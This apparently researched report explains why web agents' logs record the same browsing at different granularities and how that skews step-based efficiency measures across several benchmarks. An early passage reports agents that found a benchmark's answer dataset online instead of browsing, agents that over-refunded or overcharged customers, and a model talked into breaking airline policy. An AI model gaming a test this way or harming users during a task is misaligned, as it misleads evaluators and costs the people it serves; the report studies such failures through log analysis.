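# Comparing web agents by their recorded actions: why logs differ in detail and what can be done about it

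## What an agent's log records and who writes it

A web agent is a language model with software that lets it read and operate web pages to finish a task. A person types a request in ordinary language, and the agent opens pages, clicks buttons and fills in forms until it submits an answer or reaches a limit on steps or time. While it works, the software around the model records what the agent saw and did in a log. Researchers read these logs to compare agents. This is difficult because the logging software differs between agents and records different amounts of detail, so two logs of the same browsing can have very different lengths.

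Most evaluations of web agents start from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a way to decide whether each attempt succeeded. The usual result is a success rate, the share of tasks the agent completed.

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) provides self-hosted copies of four kinds of site (a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting platform and a content management system), tools such as a map, and 812 tasks to carry out with them. Because researchers run the copies themselves, they can reset every site to the same starting state and check success against a stored answer or by inspecting the site's state, for instance by looking for a new order in its database.

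*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) instead introduces a benchmark on live websites, Online-Mind2Web. It has 300 tasks on 136 sites and lists the number of steps a human annotator needed for each task. Live pages change too often for fixed checks to last, so either people or an LLM judge grade the attempts. An LLM judge is a language model that reads the log of an attempt and decides whether the agent succeeded.

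A success rate leaves out how the agent succeeded, how much time and money it used and what side effects it had. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases that could be found only by reading the logs. Some web agents found the benchmark's own dataset on Hugging Face, a site where researchers publish data and models, so their correct answers were not evidence of browsing skill. Other agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. In a simulated airline help desk, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same score, but users talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's policy roughly four times as often. In tests by Xue and colleagues, OpenAI's agent Operator completed 61% of the Online-Mind2Web tasks but spent up to 44 minutes on the hard ones. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025),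 which compares many models and scaffolds, reports cost alongside accuracy. Reading long logs with language models is expensive and introduces errors, and Kirgis and colleagues concede that the method is imperfect. They answer the objection that users care about outcomes by arguing that a benchmark has to predict behaviour elsewhere, and an agent that succeeded by a shortcut may fail when the setting changes slightly. Their cases show that these problems occur but do not establish how common they are.

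### The software around the model

The scaffold is the software that shows the model the page, passes its actions to the browser and usually writes the log. The harness is the software that runs the evaluation. It starts the agent on each task, stores the logs and applies the grading. Kirgis and colleagues make the same distinction but note that it is not always clear in practice, since some benchmarks include their own scaffolding and model providers build parts of the scaffolding into their interfaces. OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* uses "harness" for the program that carries out the model's clicks, which is a scaffold in this report's terms.

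The layer below the scaffold is the browser driver, a library that lets a program operate a browser. Playwright is a common example. The last layer is the web page, which registers browser events, the signals that a key press or mouse click triggers in the page. The model, scaffold, driver and page can each leave a record, and each record has its own unit.

### One action on its way to the page

An agent's work begins with an observation, which is whatever the scaffold shows the model of the current page. In WebArena, the observation consists of the open tabs and the current page's address and content. The content can be a screenshot, the raw HTML or an accessibility tree, which is a compact outline of each relevant element's role, text and properties. In one model call, the model receives the observation and replies with one or more actions. An action is a single browser operation, such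 as clicking a button or typing a phrase.

In an example from OpenAI's developer documentation, the model has to enter a word in a search box. One model call returns an ordered list of two actions, a left click at a given point on the screen and then the typing of "penguin". Nothing has happened in the browser yet. The reply has the status "completed", but OpenAI explains that this means only that the model has finished generating the request, which the developer's own application must still execute. A log made at this stage therefore records requested actions, some of which may not have been carried out.

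The scaffold then turns the request into something the driver can run. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) describes one way to do this. BrowserGym is a common interface between web agents and several benchmarks, and it attaches an identifier to every element on a page. To press the upvote button on a forum post, the model can write `click("169")`, which BrowserGym converts into Playwright code. The model could also give the button's coordinates, focus the button and press Enter, or, if the researcher allows it, write the Playwright code itself. Each method produces the same upvote, but the text of the logged action differs.

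A scaffold's developers decide how much of this it records. Browser Use is a widely available scaffold, and its documentation page *Output Format* lists separate functions for retrieving the model's outputs, its reasoning, the actions with their parameters, the results, the screenshots and the errors. Another function returns the number of steps, which can differ from the number of actions because a step can contain up to four actions by default. Two researchers could therefore report different lengths for the same log if one counted steps and the other counted actions.

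The driver takes steps that are not in the model's request. According to Playwright's *Actions*, before clicking an element the driver waits until it is visible and has stopped moving, scrolls it into view, and checks that nothing covers it. If the element detaches from the page in the meantime, Playwright tries again. Playwright can store its own log, called a trace. Playwright's *Trace viewer* displays one entry per driver action, with the time taken and copies of the page from before, during and after the action. It also shows network requests and console messages. The trace describes in detail what the browser did, but it does not include the model's reasoning, which belongs to a different layer.

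Sometimes the driver receives an action but can't carry it out. In an example from Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues, an agent tries to click the "Google Search" button while the menu of suggested searches covers it. Playwright raises an error, and BrowserGym passes the message to the model in the next observation so that the agent can correct itself. A log of actions would contain this click even though the button never received it.

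Typing shows most clearly that events in the page are a different unit from the model's actions. Playwright's `fill()` command enters a whole text at once and triggers an input event, while `pressSequentially()` types character by character with all the keyboard events of a real user. If the model's action is "type penguin", the page receives one input event under `fill()` and seven key presses under `pressSequentially()`. Each key press also involves separate events for the key going down and coming up, with the character arriving in between. A count of events inside the page, such as a site's analytics script might make, therefore depends partly on how the driver carries out each action.

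The harness can also keep its own records, above all these layers. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues describe how AgentLab, the toolkit that runs evaluations on BrowserGym, stores the goal, observation, action and prompt for each step, along with the versions of the benchmark and software packages. The harness is also the natural place to record the grade.

### Trajectory, log and step

Zhou and colleagues set out the agent's loop formally. A site has a set of possible states $\mathcal{S}$, and the agent has a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$ and a set of possible observations $\mathcal{O}$. A transition function $\mathcal{T}: \mathcal{S} \times \mathcal{A} \to \mathcal{S}$ gives the state that follows when the agent takes an action in a given state. At time $t$ the agent chooses an action $a_t$ on the basis of the task instruction $i$, the current observation $o_t$, and all the earlier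 actions and observations. The trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions in one attempt:

$$o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \ldots, o_n, a_n$$

A separate function, $r(a_1, \ldots, a_n, s_1, \ldots, s_n)$, determines success from the actions and the site's states. For a task such as placing an order, the grader checks the site's state directly, so the log's level of detail doesn't affect the verdict. An LLM judge uses the log as its evidence, so its verdict can depend on how much the log records.

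The log is the stored record of a trajectory, though it may omit parts of the trajectory or include other material. Kirgis and colleagues recommend that it also cover what comes before and after the trajectory. Before the agent acts, the log should record everything it receives, including the task instructions, the scaffold's configuration and any system prompt (standing instructions to the model). Afterward, it should record the agent's final answer and the grading, including what the grader received, the rubric it applied and its decision. The task comes from the benchmark, the scaffold's developers write further prompts, and the model's provider may add more, so even reconstructing what the model received can take some work.

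A step is whatever a given log counts as one entry, which may be an action, a model call or a line of summary. Granularity is how much behaviour one logged step covers. In the notation of Zhou and colleagues, every action has a fresh observation before it, so a step can only be one observation and the action that follows. This pairing fails when a model replies with several actions together. The model then chooses the second action without having seen the effect of the first, and there may be no observation between the two to record.

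### An invented flight search

Suppose that three agents, A, B and C, receive the same task: find the cheapest nonstop flight from Boston to Chicago on a given date. The agents and their logs are invented. All three take the same ten actions on the same travel site:

1. click the origin field
2. type "Boston"
3. pick the suggested airport
4. click the destination field
5. type "Chicago"
6. pick the suggested airport
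7. pick the date
8. tick "nonstop"
9. press the search button
10. sort the results by price

Eight of these actions are clicks and two are typing. If the driver types letter by letter, "Boston" takes six key presses and "Chicago" takes seven. If we count one event per click or key press, the page registers 21 events. If the driver instead fills each field at once, the page registers eight clicks and two input events, ten in all.

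Agent A's scaffold writes an entry for every action. Agent B's scaffold writes an entry for every model call. Agent B makes three calls, with actions 1 to 7 in the first reply, 8 and 9 in the second, and 10 in the third. Agent C is a commercial product that shows its user one line to the effect that it searched for nonstop flights and sorted them by price.

| Record | What one entry covers | Entries |
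|---|---|---|
| Agent A's log | one action | 10 |
| Agent B's log | one model call | 3 |
| Agent C's log | the whole attempt | 1 |
| Events in the page, for any of the three | one click or key press | 21 |

The three agents did the same browsing, down to the key presses, but judged by the number of steps in their logs, B looks more than three times as economical as A, and C ten times. B's step count does show that its model looked at the page only three times, which could matter for cost or for the risk of acting on an outdated view, but it doesn't measure how much the agent did in the browser. C's single line shows neither how often the model looked at the page nor how much the agent did.

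WebArena lets an agent specify an element by its coordinates or by an identifier, and Zhou and colleagues say that step counts are still a fair way to compare agents. They have a good case within WebArena, provided that every agent uses the same list of actions and every log gives each action its own entry, because a click is then one step however the agent specifies its target. Of the three logs in the example, only A's gives each action its own entry.

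## Why the same browsing is logged as few steps or many

Agent B in the flight search logged three steps because its scaffold wrote one entry for each model call. Another agent could also log three steps by opening a results page whose URL already contained both airports and the date, ticking "nonstop" and sorting by price. The two logs would be equally long, although agent B performed ten actions in the browser and the other agent performed three.

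Two agents' logs can differ because the agents behaved differently or because their software recorded the same behaviour differently. Behaviour here means which actions reached the page and how often the model looked at it. To separate the two causes, imagine a recorder inside the browser that notes every click, key press and page load in the same way for every agent. If two runs produce the same browser record but logs of different lengths, the logging probably accounts for the difference. The recorder would not show when the model looked at the page, which matters for agents that send several actions at once.

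### The list of available actions

A model can take only the actions that its scaffold offers. OpenAI's computer tool lets it click, double-click, drag, move the mouse, scroll, press a key, type, wait and take a screenshot. The model aims the mouse by giving a position on the screen. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* describes a similar set of 17 tools for operating a whole desktop. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* describes 27 tools for tasks inside web pages, plus four that developers can switch on. With these, the model can aim at a screen position or at a page element, using a reference such as `ref_2` that the software assigns when it reads the page.

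A simple click is one entry under either method, but the counts differ for controls that take several movements to operate. With a mouse alone, choosing from a dropdown menu takes a click to open it, a click on the option and perhaps a scroll in between, whereas Anthropic's `form_input` tool sets the value in one action. A drag can be one entry, or three if the model uses separate tools to press the button, move the pointer and release the button. One use of the `key` tool can repeat a key up to 100 times. When a button is below the visible part of the page, a model that works from coordinates has to scroll first, but Playwright scrolls for a model that names the element.

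Developers can also write their own larger actions. Browser Use accepts ordinary Python functions as extra tools (Zunic, 2026, *browser-use 1.0.8*), so a developer could supply one function that fills in a whole address form, and a log of tool calls would show one action for ten fields. If the function clicks and types in each field as the agent would have, only the recording changes. The behaviour changes too if the function sets the values directly, and the page may then register no key presses.

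Composite actions have no agreed size. In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) tried to list the basic interactions that web tasks require. Claude Opus 4.8 labelled 15,700 tasks from existing benchmarks and produced 139 candidates. The researchers merged near-duplicates, added interactions that the benchmarks lacked and later dropped those that annotators rarely used, which left 37. Each has a single purpose, such as filtering items with a slider or editing a spreadsheet cell, but may take several browser actions. The researchers therefore set rules for where each interaction starts and ends in a trajectory, though another team could reasonably draw the boundaries elsewhere.

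### Several actions in one model call

In the 0.x versions of Browser Use, a step is one model call, and the default limit on actions per step has changed. Tessl, a third-party site, lists a limit of ten for version 0.7.0. One edition of Browser Use's documentation gives five, and Browser Use's *All Parameters* gives four. An agent that fills in ten fields with one action each needs at least one step with a limit of ten, two with a limit of five and three with a limit of four. It may need more, because the scaffold stops running a step's actions when the page changes. Two researchers who both report "steps in Browser Use" may therefore be using different units, and readers need the version and the setting to compare their counts.

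With OpenAI's computer tool, the application runs all the actions in a call before sending back one new screenshot. Anthropic calls this a batch action, and in its example the model clicks a search box, types "install" and presses Enter in one turn. A developer whose software can handle only one action at a time can turn batching off, but the same search then takes three turns instead of one. This increases the number of steps from one to three in a log with an entry per turn, while a log with an entry per action has three steps either way.

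Batches also complicate the count when an action fails. Later actions usually depend on earlier ones, so Anthropic tells developers to stop at the first failure. Every requested action still needs a result, so the skipped ones receive an error message that they were not executed. If the click on the search box fails, the log contains three requests and three results, although nothing reached the search box. The total is therefore three actions if a researcher counts requests, but zero if they count only successes.

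Batching actions into one call changes the agent's behaviour as well as the log. When all goes well, the page receives the same click, text and Enter key whether they came from one call or three, but an agent that batches them looks at the page less often. This matters if typing opens a menu of suggested searches, like the one that covered the "Google Search" button in BrowserGym. A model that receives a new observation after typing can choose a suggestion or close the menu, though it may still fail to notice the problem. If the model sent all three actions together, it chose to press Enter before the menu appeared.

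Developers try to limit the risk that an agent acts on an outdated view of the screen. OpenAI, in its sample code for agents that write scripts, instructs the model to check the screen after a short group of actions. Anthropic notes that its model typically ends a batch with a screenshot. A model call can still contain several browser actions, so researchers need to know what each call contained to convert between counts of calls and actions.

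### Scripts in place of actions

A model can also write a program that operates the browser. OpenAI recommends this method over the computer tool for its model GPT-6 Astra. The application gives the model a function that accepts a script, runs it in an isolated browser or desktop, and returns the output, including any screenshots. One call can combine actions, loops and conditions. The computer tool remains available, so the same model's log may contain scripts in one application and individual clicks in another.

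Browser Use has moved in the same direction. Its command-line tool now gives the agent a small Python harness that it can edit, instead of a fixed menu of actions. Version 1.0 of its Python library, released in November 2026, also uses scripts. According to Browser Use, a step is now one model request in which the agent writes one block of Python, runs it in a session that stays open and reads the output. Zunic gives an example in which a single block opens a tab, clicks element 41 and runs JavaScript in the page. A log that records each operation would have three entries for this block, but Browser Use 1.0 counts it as one step. The meaning of "step" has therefore changed within one product, from a call with a short list of actions to a call with a program.

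A script doesn't always show how many actions the agent took. For example, a script might click "next page" until the button disappears, copying the prices from each page. It makes two clicks on a shop with three pages of results and 39 on a shop with 40 pages, but the script and the step count are the same in both cases. To count the clicks, a researcher needs either a trace from the browser driver or the script's output, if it printed one line per page.

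Scripts, like batches, reduce how often the model looks at the page. A script can compensate a little by testing whether a menu is open and closing it before continuing, in which case code makes the decision that the model would otherwise have made from a new observation. Scripts can also act on a page in ways that a mouse can't. One of the methods that Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues list for pressing an upvote button uses JavaScript to find the form containing a certain number and trigger its button from within the page. The button receives a click event, but no pointer moves and no mouse button goes down. Browser Use also gives its agent a function that requests an address directly from Python, so some scripts don't need the browser for every page.

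### Planners and workers

Some agents divide the work between a planner, which chooses what to do next, and a worker, which operates the page. Pham-Dinh and colleagues built MiniWebAgent this way after finding that a small model's gains from training on single interactions did not carry over to whole tasks. The planner receives the page's address, its interactive elements and a screenshot, but can't act on the page. At each turn it either gives a final answer or passes a short instruction to the worker. The worker then takes up to 15 actions and reports what it did and whether the page changed.

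Suppose the planner gives five instructions and the worker takes six actions for each. The planner's log has six entries, five instructions and a final answer, while the worker's log has 30. If each of the worker's actions takes one model call, a log of all model calls has 36. These logs describe the same run and differ only in what the developers recorded. Dividing the work between a planner and a worker, however, is partly a difference in behaviour, because the planner adds model calls and bases its decisions partly on the worker's reports.

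Dividing an agent into several roles can also make its log longer than its list of actions. Mobile-Agent-v3, an agent that operates phones, uses one component to plan, one to act, one to check the result and one to take notes. A single tap may then appear in the log beside a plan, a check and a note. A reader who counts all of these as steps would greatly overestimate how much the agent did on the phone.

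Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GUIGuard-Bench*, store each step at two levels. They collected 241 runs by agents on phones and desktop computers, with 4,080 screenshots, to study how well models recognise private information on a screen and how well agents plan when it is masked. Mobile-Agent-v3 produced the phone runs, and an agent named Agent S3 produced the desktop runs. For each step, the dataset contains a semantic action, which describes the operation, and a raw action, which the software can execute. For a tap on a search bar, the description might read "tap the search bar" while the raw action gives the type of gesture and its coordinates. The two agents supply this information from different fields:

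| Common field | Phone agent | Desktop agent |
|---|---|---|
| Step number | order of lines in the file, or of actions | the agent's step number, after removal of setup rows |
| Semantic action | the acting component's description | a call to one of the agent's own functions |
| Raw action | an action with its parameters | code, often in Python |
| Result | the checking component's verdict | a written reflection, a check in the next step or a status field |

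Keeping both levels lets a reader follow the agent's purpose in one field and see the operation in the other, but it doesn't make the phone and desktop steps the same size. A semantic action is a sentence for one agent and a function call for the other. The desktop agent's raw action is often Python code, which may contain more than one operation. Wang and colleagues also stopped runs at 30 steps and cut the ends off some failed ones to avoid repeated screenshots. These decisions were sensible for a study of privacy, but any comparison of the stored runs' lengths would partly reflect them.

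### Waits, screenshots and retries

Many entries record work that supports the browsing without advancing the task. OpenAI's computer tool treats waiting and taking a screenshot as actions, just like clicking and typing. OpenAI notes that the first call may contain only a screenshot, so a log can begin with an entry that didn't change the page. Other scaffolds supply the screenshot automatically. A batch of a click, some typing and a screenshot has three entries. Anthropic also lets the application attach the screenshot to the result of the typing, which leaves two entries while the model sees the same image. In OpenClaw, an agent with its own browser tool, opening a page also returns a summary of its contents, so the agent doesn't need another call to read it. The log is shorter there because the agent made one fewer request, though it browsed the same way.

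The same two-second wait for a page to settle may appear in one log and not in another. Browser Use's *Available Tools*, which covers the 0.x versions, lists a `wait` action, and a model that uses it leaves an entry in the log. Playwright waits for a button to stop moving as part of the click, so the model's log contains only the click.

Scrolling is harder to classify because it changes the model's view of the page without changing anything on the site. The number of scrolls also depends on how far each one moves. Anthropic's scroll tool moves by one to ten notches of a mouse wheel, with a default of three. Moving down 12 notches takes four default scrolls or two scrolls of six, and if the model has already identified the target element, one `scroll_to` can reach it. Researchers can reasonably count scrolls or leave them out, as long as they apply the same rule to every agent.

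Failed requests to the model also take time without producing any action in the browser. When a request fails, the 0.x versions of Browser Use typically try five times, with growing pauses, and then switch to a backup model if the developer has set one. Version 1.0 reserves the last permitted request for submitting a result, and may make one more to repair it. After the run, Browser Use asks the same model to judge whether the agent succeeded. This judgement doesn't count towards the run's time limit, but Zunic notes that the reported cost includes it. Anyone who divides that cost by the number of browsing steps will therefore overstate the cost of a step, unless they turn the judge off or subtract its cost.

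### Shortcuts

Some logs are short because the agent took a shorter route. To search a shop for kettles, an agent can click the search box, type "kettle" and press Enter. It can also open the results page directly, using an address that already contains "kettle", which takes one action. This involves no clicks or key presses in the search box, so the imagined recorder in the browser would also show a shorter run. If both routes lead to the same results, the shorter one is more efficient, and a measure of efficiency should reflect that.

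The number of logged steps may depend more on the scaffold than on the model. Anthropic's browser tool has an action for opening an address. OpenAI's computer tool doesn't, so the model has to click the address bar, type the address and press Enter, which is possible only if the bar is on the screen. Browser Use's 0.x versions offer a single `search` action for queries to Google, Bing or DuckDuckGo. By default they also open any address that appears in the task, so a request that includes a shop's address instead of only its name can save the agent an action. In version 1.0, developers can switch on a search function that uses Browser Use's own paid service and gives the agent results without it having to operate a search page.

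Other shortcuts shift work from the agent to other software. Browser Use's cloud browsers, for example, include software that solves CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out programs. The agent calls one function and waits, so its log has one entry instead of the clicks needed to solve the puzzle itself. The agent does less this way, but the system as a whole may not, because the site still has to receive a solution.

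The table shows how each design choice affects the step count and what a reader can learn about that choice from the log alone.

| Design choice | Effect on step count | Kind of difference | Does the log alone reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger actions in the list | One entry replaces several clicks or key presses | Recording; also behaviour if the action sets values directly | Yes for documented actions; for a developer's own function, only with its code |
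| Several actions per model call | Fewer steps if a step is a call; no change if a step is an action | Both: same actions on the page, fewer looks at it | Yes, if each entry lists its actions and which of them ran |
| Scripts | One step can hold any number of operations | Both | Partly: the script shows the operations, but may not show how often a loop ran |
| Planner and workers | Few entries for the planner, many for the worker, most if the log keeps every role | Mostly recording; extra model calls are behaviour | Only if each entry names the component that wrote it |
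| Waits, screenshots, scrolls and retries | More entries if the log includes them | Mostly recording | Yes for labelled entries; no for waits and retries inside the software |
| Shortcuts | Fewer entries because the agent does less | Behaviour | Usually, if the log keeps addresses and function names |

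## What step size does to measures of efficiency

If one agent finishes a task in 20 steps and another takes 60, the first seems more efficient. Researchers measure efficiency by comparing an agent's step count with a person's, or by dividing its score by its step count. Both measures depend on how much behaviour each logged step covers.

The invented flight search is a convenient test of each formula because agents A, B and C took the same ten actions but logged them as ten, three and one steps.

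### The formulas and a change of unit

For Online-Mind2Web, Xue and colleagues define an efficiency score $E$:

$$E = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{h_k}$$

Here $K$ is the number of tasks the agent completed, $n_k$ is the number of steps it took on task $k$, and $h_k$ is the number of steps in the human reference for that task. A lower $E$ is better, and 1.0 means the agent took as many steps as the human. If the human reference for the flight search has ten steps, $E$ is 1.0 for agent A, 0.3 for agent B and 0.1 for agent C. Although $E$ divides steps by steps, the unit cancels only if the agent's steps and the human's are the same size.

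Success weighted by path length is an older measure from research on agents that find their way through buildings. With $r_i$ equal to 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $\ell_i$ for the length of the shortest path and $p_i$ for the length of the agent's path, it is

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i \, \frac{\ell_i}{\max(p_i, \ell_i)}$$

In a building both lengths are distances, and a metre is the same for every agent. On the web the lengths would be step counts. The formula can't exceed 1, so agents A, B and C all score 1.0, but the score still depends on what the log counts as a step. If agent B had wandered around the site and taken 30 actions in ten model calls, it would still score 1.0 with a log that counted calls, and only 0.33 with one that counted actions.

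Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025), in *OSWorld-Human*, use a similar ratio without the ceiling. They worked out short human solutions for the 369 tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer work that includes some browsing. Their Weighted Efficiency Score multiplies two parts:

$$\text{WES} = \left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t} r_t \, \frac{t_{\text{human}}}{t_{\text{agent}}} \right) \left( 1 - \frac{\bar{t}_{\text{fail}}}{S} \right)$$

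The first part is the average ratio of human steps to agent steps, with failed tasks counted as zero. The second is a penalty for agents that use many steps before failing, where $\bar{t}_{\text{fail}}$ is the average length of a failed run and $S$ is the agent's step limit. Changing the unit usually has little effect on the penalty, because the limit usually counts the same things as the steps. But it does change the first part, where agent B would get 3.3 for the flight search and agent C would get 10.

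Abhyankar and colleagues also counted the steps in each human solution in two ways, first with every action as a step and then with one step for each group of actions that a person could carry out from a single view of the screen. The best agent, Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5, scored 15.6% against the single-action count and 9.6% against the grouped count. The ranking of the 16 agents they tested hardly changed, since the new reference was the same for all of them. Changing the unit in one agent's log is more harmful because it changes only that agent's score.

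A fixed conversion rate would not correct for this, because the effect of grouping varies by application. Grouping shortened the average human solution from 5.8 steps to 4.3 in Chrome, but from 13.2 to 4.5 in a spreadsheet program, where many consecutive actions barely change the screen. The paper's headline finding, that the best agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times more steps than necessary, should also be read with care. The two figures are Agent S2's success rate of 41.4% divided by each of its two scores, so they combine extra steps on successful tasks with the penalty for failed ones.

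A further measure, Trajectory Efficiency, comes from Jang, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Odysseys*. It does without a human reference:

$$\text{Traj. Eff.} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{s_i}{n_i}$$

The numerator $s_i$ is the agent's score on task $i$, from 0 to 1, and $n_i$ is the number of steps it took. Jang and colleagues chose this form because nobody knows the smallest number of steps their tasks require. The result is a score per step, which is useful for comparing agents only if their steps are the same size.

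Some benchmarks instead compare an agent's steps with a reference path one by one. This is common with stored copies of web pages, where, as Xue and colleagues point out, the agent can't explore and has to follow the annotated path. Benchmarks differ in what they accept as a match. In a simple version with $m$ reference steps, $b_j$ is the agent's entry at position $j$, $b_j^*$ is the reference step there, and the bracket equals 1 when they match:

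$$M = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \left[\, b_j = b_j^* \,\right]$$

Agent A matches all ten steps. Agent B's first entry contains seven actions, so the entry as a whole matches no step, and neither of its other two entries matches one. A grader that compared only the first action in each entry would give agent B one match out of ten, and a grader that unpacked the entries would give it ten. Coarse logging therefore worsens an agent's result here but improves it under $E$. An agent that opens the results page directly by its address also scores zero, although that route is shorter.

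| Measure | Better when | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $E$ | lower | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Success weighted by path length | higher | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Weighted Efficiency Score, before the penalty | higher | 1.0 | 3.3 | 10 |
| Trajectory Efficiency, if the task earns full marks | higher | 10% | 33% | 100% |
| Step-by-step match, entries compared whole | higher | 100% | 0% | 0% |

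Agent C is an extreme case, but real logs also contain one-step successes, including some in WebGraphEval, a framework for merging different agents' logs.

### Odysseys in calls and in actions

Odysseys has 200 long tasks on the live web, many of them built from the browsing histories of paid participants. In one task, the agent must find ten knee surgeons in New York, list them in a spreadsheet and leave each surgeon's page open in a tab. Each task has 6.1 criteria on average. A language model judges each criterion separately, and the score $s_i$ is the share of criteria the agent met. Jang and colleagues ran eight models with a limit of 100 steps.

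Claude Opus 4.6 met all the criteria on 44.5% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 on 33.5%. But GPT-5.4 had the highest Trajectory Efficiency, 1.15% against 1.06% for Opus 4.6, because it took fewer steps on average (64.4 against 81.3).

Opus 4.6 returned exactly one action per model call in every task, while GPT-5.4 returned an average of 2.03 and as many as 24. About half of GPT-5.4's calls (49.1%) contained two or more actions, so those calls must have averaged about three.

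Whether this affects the ranking depends on what Jang and colleagues counted as a step, which they describe in two ways. They write that the denominator counts "environment steps", which could mean actions carried out in the browser. In the next sentence they define the step count as the number of model calls, one for each round of observing and acting. They seem more likely to have counted calls, because the second description is more specific and the two agree if an environment step is one such round.

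If the published figures count calls, GPT-5.4's 64.4 steps contained about 131 actions, compared with 81.3 for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4's efficiency then falls from 1.15% to about 0.57% per action (1.15% divided by 2.03). Opus 4.6 stays at 1.06%, nearly twice as high, and takes first place. If the published figures already count actions, GPT-5.4 keeps its narrow lead per action and has a much larger lead per call.

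| What the published steps are | Efficiency per | GPT-5.4 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | call (published) | 1.15% | 1.06% |
| Model calls | action (recalculated) | about 0.57% | 1.06% |
| Actions | action (published) | 1.15% | 1.06% |
| Actions | call (recalculated) | about 2.3% | 1.06% |

The recalculated figures are approximate because they use GPT-5.4's average of 2.03 actions per call to adjust Trajectory Efficiency, which is averaged over tasks, and GPT-5.4 may have batched more on some tasks than on others. Short, successful tasks add most to the measure, so if GPT-5.4 sent its actions one at a time on those, its figure per action would be higher than 0.57%. But it would stay ahead of Opus 4.6 only if it averaged fewer than about 1.08 actions per call on those tasks, which seems unlikely given its overall average.

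Jang and colleagues consider batching a real gain because fewer calls to the model mean less waiting, and they suggest training models to do it. This is a good reason to report efficiency per call. But a reader who wants to know which agent took the more direct route through the websites needs efficiency per action, and on the more likely reading, the models rank in the opposite order by that measure.

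Counting actions doesn't fully measure efficiency either, because one action can do much more than another. In the surgeon task, GPT-5.4 wrote the whole table into a single Python action, which copied it to the clipboard and pasted it into the spreadsheet. Jang and colleagues saw this method in eight runs. An agent that filled in the cells one at a time would need dozens of actions for the same table.

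Apart from the problem of units, Trajectory Efficiency can be high for a model that meets the easy criteria and then gives up. GPT-5.4 mini reached 1.12%, above Opus 4.6, although it fully completed only 10.5% of the tasks. It stopped after 41.7 steps on average, with 38.4% of the available marks.

### Step budgets

Most benchmarks stop an agent after a fixed number of steps, so the definition of a step can also affect the success rate. If the Odysseys limit counts calls, 100 steps allowed Opus 4.6 at most 100 actions and GPT-5.4 about 203, at its average number of actions per call.

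Opus 4.6 reached the step limit on 39% of the tasks. When Jang and colleagues raised the limit to 200, the share of tasks it fully completed rose from 44.5% to 76.5%. Its Trajectory Efficiency barely changed, from 1.06% to 1.08%, which they interpret as a sign that the additional steps were still useful. The two efficiency figures are comparable as far as units go, because both come from the same model taking one action per call. More steps don't help every model. On a subset of 76 hard tasks, Qwen-3.5-9B had fully completed one task after 100 steps and no others by step 200.

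Comparing Opus 4.6 at 200 steps with GPT-5.4 at 100 would allow the two leading models a similar number of actions. The gap in fully completed tasks then grows from 11 percentage points to 43. GPT-5.4 often stopped well before the limit, so it isn't clear that a lower limit would have hurt it much. An equal time limit might also favour GPT-5.4, since Opus 4.6 needs about half an hour for its first 100 steps.

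Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the same imbalance in *ComponentBench*, a benchmark of 2,910 short tasks, each about one part of a web page, such as a date picker or a slider. They ran six models in four ways, with a limit of 20 steps. In three of these, a step was one action. The fourth used Browser Use, whose steps could hold up to four actions, so the same limit allowed up to 80. Browser Use had the highest success rate for every model, and Guan and colleagues attribute part of this to the larger allowance. Browser Use also gave the models more information about the page's structure, so the allowance alone can't explain the result. Browser Use did worst on dragging tasks despite the larger allowance.

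The efficiency results from Guan and colleagues show that a difference in units need not undermine a finding. With Browser Use, Gemini 3 Flash completed 95.2% of the tasks, but only 56.1% within the number of steps a human took. When it worked from a screenshot and an accessibility tree, one action at a time, it completed 89.6%, and 74.7% within the human step count. Guan and colleagues call the Browser Use efficiency figures optimistic because each step may hold several actions. Counting those actions separately could only make Browser Use look less efficient, so it would still be the less efficient method. In Odysseys, the difference in units matters because the correction works against the published order.

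When agents are compared with humans, the human step count also depends on what counts as a step. Guan and colleagues merged consecutive key presses in the human recordings, removed accidental resets and kept the shorter of two attempts. The median task then took two human steps, so a single extra log entry for a scroll or a wait would put an agent 50% over the human count.

### Operator and the human reference

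In their 2025 tests, Xue and colleagues found that OpenAI's Operator took 2.6 times as many steps as the human reference on the tasks it completed, while the other five agents took about as many as the human. They attribute the difference to Operator's extensive exploration of websites, whereas the other agents tended to commit to one route and get stuck if it failed.

If differences in logging explained the whole gap, about three in five of Operator's steps would have to be entries that the other agents' logs left out or merged. Some difference of this kind is likely. Operator had no programming interface, so Xue and colleagues copied its action descriptions and screenshots from its web page. For SeeAct, Agent-E and Browser Use, they built entries from page elements and operations such as "click" and "type". SeeAct and Agent-E received screenshots that extended beyond the visible part of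 the page, whereas Operator had to scroll. If the human annotators didn't count scrolls as steps, a log that included scrolls would be longer than the reference even if the agent followed the human's route exactly.

Step limits probably widened the gap. SeeAct, Agent-E and Browser Use had to stop after 25 steps. Since $E$ covers only successful tasks, any task they would have needed more than 25 steps to complete was left out of their averages. On a task that took the human 11 steps, their ratio could be at most about 2.3 (25 divided by 11), so they could not have reached Operator's average on any of the hard tasks. Xue and colleagues report no such limit for Operator, whose runs often had more than 100 screenshots.

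The agents also completed different tasks. The weaker agents completed only about 30% of the benchmark, and Operator's average includes successes on tasks they failed. Comparing only the tasks that every agent completed would remove this difference.

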